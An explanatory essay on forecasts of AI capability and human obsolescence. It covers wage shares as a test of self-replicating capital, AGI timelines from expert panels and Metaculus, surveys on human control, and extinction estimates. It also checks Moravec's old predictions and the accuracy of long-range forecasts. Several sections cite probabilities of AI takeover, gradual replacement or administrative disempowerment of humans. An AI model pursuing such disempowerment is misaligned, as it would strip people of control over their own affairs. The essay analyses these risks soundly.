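People's ability to regain lost influence would also depend on whether machines still needed human work. In an interview for Forethought, Philip Trammell discussed how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. If capital became fully self-replicating, machines could build and maintain more machines without human work, and people could no longer halt the machine economy by going on strike.

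One way to look for this would be to trace the wages in a machine's price through the whole supply chain. Suppose that for every £100 of robots it sells, a factory pays £20 in wages, keeps £30 as profit and spends £50 on parts and equipment. If all its suppliers, and their suppliers, divide their income in the same way, the total paid for human work is

20 + 10 + 5 + … = £40

The factory's own wage bill accounts for only half of this. If the factory replaced all its workers with machines but its suppliers changed nothing, £20 of every £100 would still go to human work elsewhere. Even with robots building robots in the factory, production would still depend on miners, chip engineers and lorry drivers. Before concluding that machines had replaced humans, researchers would need to see the total paid for human work approach zero across both the factory and its suppliers.

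Even if very little money went to wages, people might still be needed. A technician who earned £1 of every £100 could still stop production if nobody could replace her. We would therefore need evidence about which tasks machines cannot yet do, as well as wage statistics. Building the chips and data centres that AI runs on still takes a great many people, so AI is a long way from reproducing itself without human labour.

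## What do forecasts say, and how reliable are they?

AI still needs many human workers, and forecasters have tried to estimate how long that will last. They have also estimated how likely people are to stay in control and to survive, which are separate questions. Typical estimates range from 80 per cent for very capable machines this century to 1 per cent for human extinction, and one person can consistently believe both.

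### When could machines do all office work?

The most detailed recent forecast of machine ability comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The institute counts a commercial AI system as AGI if it outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This is narrower than the usual definition of AGI because it doesn't require the system to do physical tasks.

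The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

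People who quote the 2050 date often leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent gives a rough estimate of the overall chance.

| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent some time between 2050 and 2065. Strictly speaking, the panel was predicting its own future opinion rather than the arrival of AGI. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report on an earlier question after critics pointed out a similar confusion.

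Forecasters also distinguish between delegating tasks and losing jobs. Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, has asked about both. In Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), the median forecast from 19 people was that 84 per cent would delegate such tasks to AI at least three times a week in 2030. In Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, the median forecast from 15 people was about 10 per cent for the same year. These groups are far too small to tell us much about 2030, but their answers show that someone can expect a lot of delegation without expecting mass unemployment.

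### Will people stay in control?

In the summer of 2022, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts and others whether AI systems in 2035 would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of 540 respondents, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023).

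The organisers emailed more than 10,000 people and encouraged them to share the link, so the respondents were a small, self-selected group rather than a random sample. In its account of the method, Pew Research Center also describes the 44 per cent as people who "hope or expect" that humans will have control, so the figure combines hopes with forecasts.

The 56 per cent figure is the share of respondents who answered no, which can differ from the probability that respondents, on average, would give to that answer. Suppose everyone who answered no was only 51 per cent sure, while everyone who answered yes was 90 per cent sure. The average probability of no would be 33 per cent, even though most people chose it.

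In their written answers, respondents disagreed about what control means. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, expected people to be able to override most automated decisions. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can already override the default settings of search engines but hardly ever do. The futurist Jamais Cascio thought the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing they were in control, because they could choose freely but only from the options a machine offered. A survey in 2035 asking people whether they felt in control would not detect this mistaken belief.

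David Duvenaud is much more pessimistic about the longer term. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80 per cent, according to Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in August 2025. "Doom" here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, whether through sudden takeover or gradual replacement. People could survive that, so the figure isn't a forecast of extinction.

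A Metaculus question on control, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, has a much earlier deadline. In January 2025 its 16 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 7.9 per cent, with a range from 3 to 23. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the same question stood at 34 per cent with hardly any bets. With so few people taking part, one or two confident newcomers could move either figure a long way. The criteria also fit the title poorly, as we have seen.

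### Will people survive?

Far more people, about 1,800, have forecast extinction by answering the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posted in 2017. Their combined estimate in October 2025 was 1 per cent. An earlier copy of the page gives the same estimate with a range from 0.1 to 8 per cent, so even forecasters near the middle of the group differed by a factor of 80.

A median can also hide a minority who think the risk is much higher. On the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, the median of 44 forecasts was 1 per cent, but the mean was 19.1 per cent. Thirty-five forecasts of 1 per cent and nine of 90 per cent would give roughly these figures. Another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, shows a similar gap, with a median of 1 per cent and a mean of 13.2 per cent.

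Forecasters have little incentive to take questions about human extinction seriously, because nobody would survive to be rewarded for predicting it correctly. A forecaster who cares only about points should give the lowest possible probability. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that different people also answer different questions, so the site's estimates on related questions can contradict one another.

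Forecasts also depend on what "human" means. The rules of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* specify biological humans, so humanity would count as extinct if everyone uploaded their minds to computers. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* counts people who voluntarily became machines as part of humanity. Its creator plans to settle it in 2100 by polling philosophers, superforecasters and superintelligences, though one reader asked what should happen if the creator had died by then.

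### What months of argument changed

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on particular dangers spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3 and 0.4 per cent. Discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

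The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for the reasons for this disagreement in a smaller project with 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but they expected one of the best to narrow it by only about 1.2 points.

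Both sides could watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree almost as much as before, so much of their disagreement must be about what happens later or how the world works in general. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts like these are closer to opinion polls than to predictions. That seems fair given how little evidence supports them, but an opinion about 2100 can still turn out to be right or wrong.

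### Checking Moravec's dates

The dates in some old forecasts have now passed. Moravec published a timetable in 1993 for four generations of general-purpose robots, and we can compare part of it with what has happened.

| Period | What Moravec expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Robots with reptile-like skills do varied jobs in factories and offices, and later in some homes | Computers became fast enough, but no such robot came into general use |
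| 2010–2020 | Robots learn from experience and begin to find work everywhere | Most working robots remained specialised |
| 2020–2030 | Robots practise in simulation and learn by watching people | Too early to judge |
| 2030–2040 | Robots understand language and reason like people | Software without a body did much of this by 2026 |

Moravec did well on hardware. He thought the first generation would need a computer that could carry out a billion instructions a second, and by 2008 an ordinary home computer could do ten billion. But that year he reported in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* that only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide and that the companies behind them were struggling or defunct. Customers had rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

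He responded by raising his estimates of the computing power needed, by a factor of 20 for a lizard-like robot and more than 30 for a human-like one. He still predicted the lizard-like robot by 2010, then two years away, and kept 2040 for a machine with human intellect. The 2010 prediction also failed.

He expected robots that clean and carry much too soon, and machines that understand language too late. He knew that reasoning was easier for computers than movement, but he expected language and general reasoning only in the last generation of robots, because he thought machines would need experience of the physical world to understand words properly. Anyone who relied on his timetable in 1993 would have expected machines to compete with cleaners long before they competed with translators.

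Moravec's prediction that humanity would comfortably "retire" around 2050 cannot be checked yet. His date matches the expert panel's median forecast for AGI, but the match is weak support for either forecast, because the panel's members could have read Moravec and his reasons for the date have not held up well.

### Milestones that came early

More recent forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, participants predicted the best scores that AI models would reach by June 2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts had given probabilities of only 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that models achieved. The reading result was hardly a surprise, but the experts underestimated progress on all three tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it even more. In a separate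 study of biological risks, most experts thought AI would not cross a particular danger threshold before 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

It happened again during the 2026 survey. The institute asked what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, measured at an 80 per cent success rate instead of the usual 50. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

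These results suggest that the panel's dates for AGI may also be too late. But forecasters have overcorrected too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and finds that only one moved their date earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. A forecaster who already expects to move her date earlier next year should do so now. Long runs of changes in one direction therefore suggest that people are reacting to the latest news or to each other.

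Early milestones are weaker evidence about whether people will keep control of AI and survive. A superforecaster who badly underestimated AI's mathematics scores could still be right that people will survive, because a machine that is good at mathematics need not be dangerous. But because AI improved faster than she expected, there is less time than she thought to find out whether such machines are dangerous.

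### How accuracy changes over decades

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn much. Many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it's unclear whether a chess computer, or anything else built by then, would count. Others were precise but came without probabilities, so confident predictions couldn't be told apart from guesses. Forecasters also rarely had much incentive to be accurate, and researchers seldom had a simple method to compare the forecasts with.

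The best modern evidence covers much shorter periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, ran for one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thought their accuracy might decline fairly slowly over longer periods, but had no data to confirm it.

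Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped to run that project, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He later found a modest exception in forecasts he had kept. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters had estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Those in 1997 had also estimated which countries' borders would change over the same periods.

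The researchers used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Giving 90 per cent to something that happens scores 0.01, and giving 90 per cent to something that doesn't scores 0.81. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table also includes a simple rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where a change actually occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

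| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons showed foresight even over 25 years. On average, they gave a probability of 72 per cent to countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other well-educated people, though both groups beat the simple rule.

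This is encouraging, but it rests on only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and only three countries that changed their status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). All three already had nuclear programmes that a specialist would have known about. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they describe the questions as easy ones from a placid period of history. AI changes quickly, and there are no past cases of machines replacing a species on which to base a forecast.

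### One event, a century away

Even a forecaster with an excellent record on short-term questions might be no better than anyone else at predicting human obsolescence. It takes roughly a hundred questions with known answers to distinguish a forecaster whose 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time from one whose 70 per cent predictions come true only 60 per cent of the time. Human obsolescence is a single question, and if it is ever settled, that will be long after most of today's forecasters have died.

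Short periods also provide little evidence about small yearly risks. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year and another puts it at 1 per cent. Over a century, the total risk is about 10 per cent for the first and 63 per cent for the second. But the first would give a 99 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second would give 90 per cent. A decade without one is therefore only weak evidence against the second forecast, since it is about 0.91 times as likely under that forecast as under the first. If the danger grows as machines improve, a quiet decade at the start is even weaker evidence.

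In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists and others how likely it was that nuclear weapons would be used in combat. The specialists gave lower probabilities for the next 10 years (5 per cent against 13) and the next 25 (11 against 18), and they scored better because no such attack occurred. But for the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same probability (40 and 42 per cent), so the specialists' better record didn't help to choose between the two forecasts.

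The researchers also recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73, so a single event would have reversed the ranking. Similarly, the superforecasters who put extinction at 1 per cent will seem right in every year that people survive, whether or not 1 per cent was a sensible estimate.

The Brier score makes this worse because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.98 and someone who gave it 0.1 per cent scores 0.998, although the second thought it a tenth as likely. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. It would give these two forecasters 4.6 and 6.9, so forecasters would have a good reason not to round a small risk down to zero.

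### What the numbers are still good for

Averaging many forecasts can remove some of the error. In the nuclear and border study, a group's average forecast was more accurate than its typical member's, and the advantage was largest over 25 years. But averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as underestimating how quickly AI will improve.

Forecasts can also improve an argument that nobody can yet settle. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought should agree in advance on questions where they expect different results, and on how much each side would change its views depending on the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a project with 22 participants, but found no question likely to resolve the disagreement by 2030.

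Rough numbers can be enough for some decisions. A student who begins a forty-year career in office work in 2026 would retire in 2066. On the panel's figures, there is about a 60 per cent chance that machines could outperform nearly everyone in her occupation before then. Even if the true figure is 40 or 80, she would have good reason to learn her profession and to save more than her parents did. A government planning its pensions could reason similarly. Relying on the date 2050 would be far less sensible for either, as would treating a 1 per cent estimate of extinction as a measured risk like the chance of a house fire.
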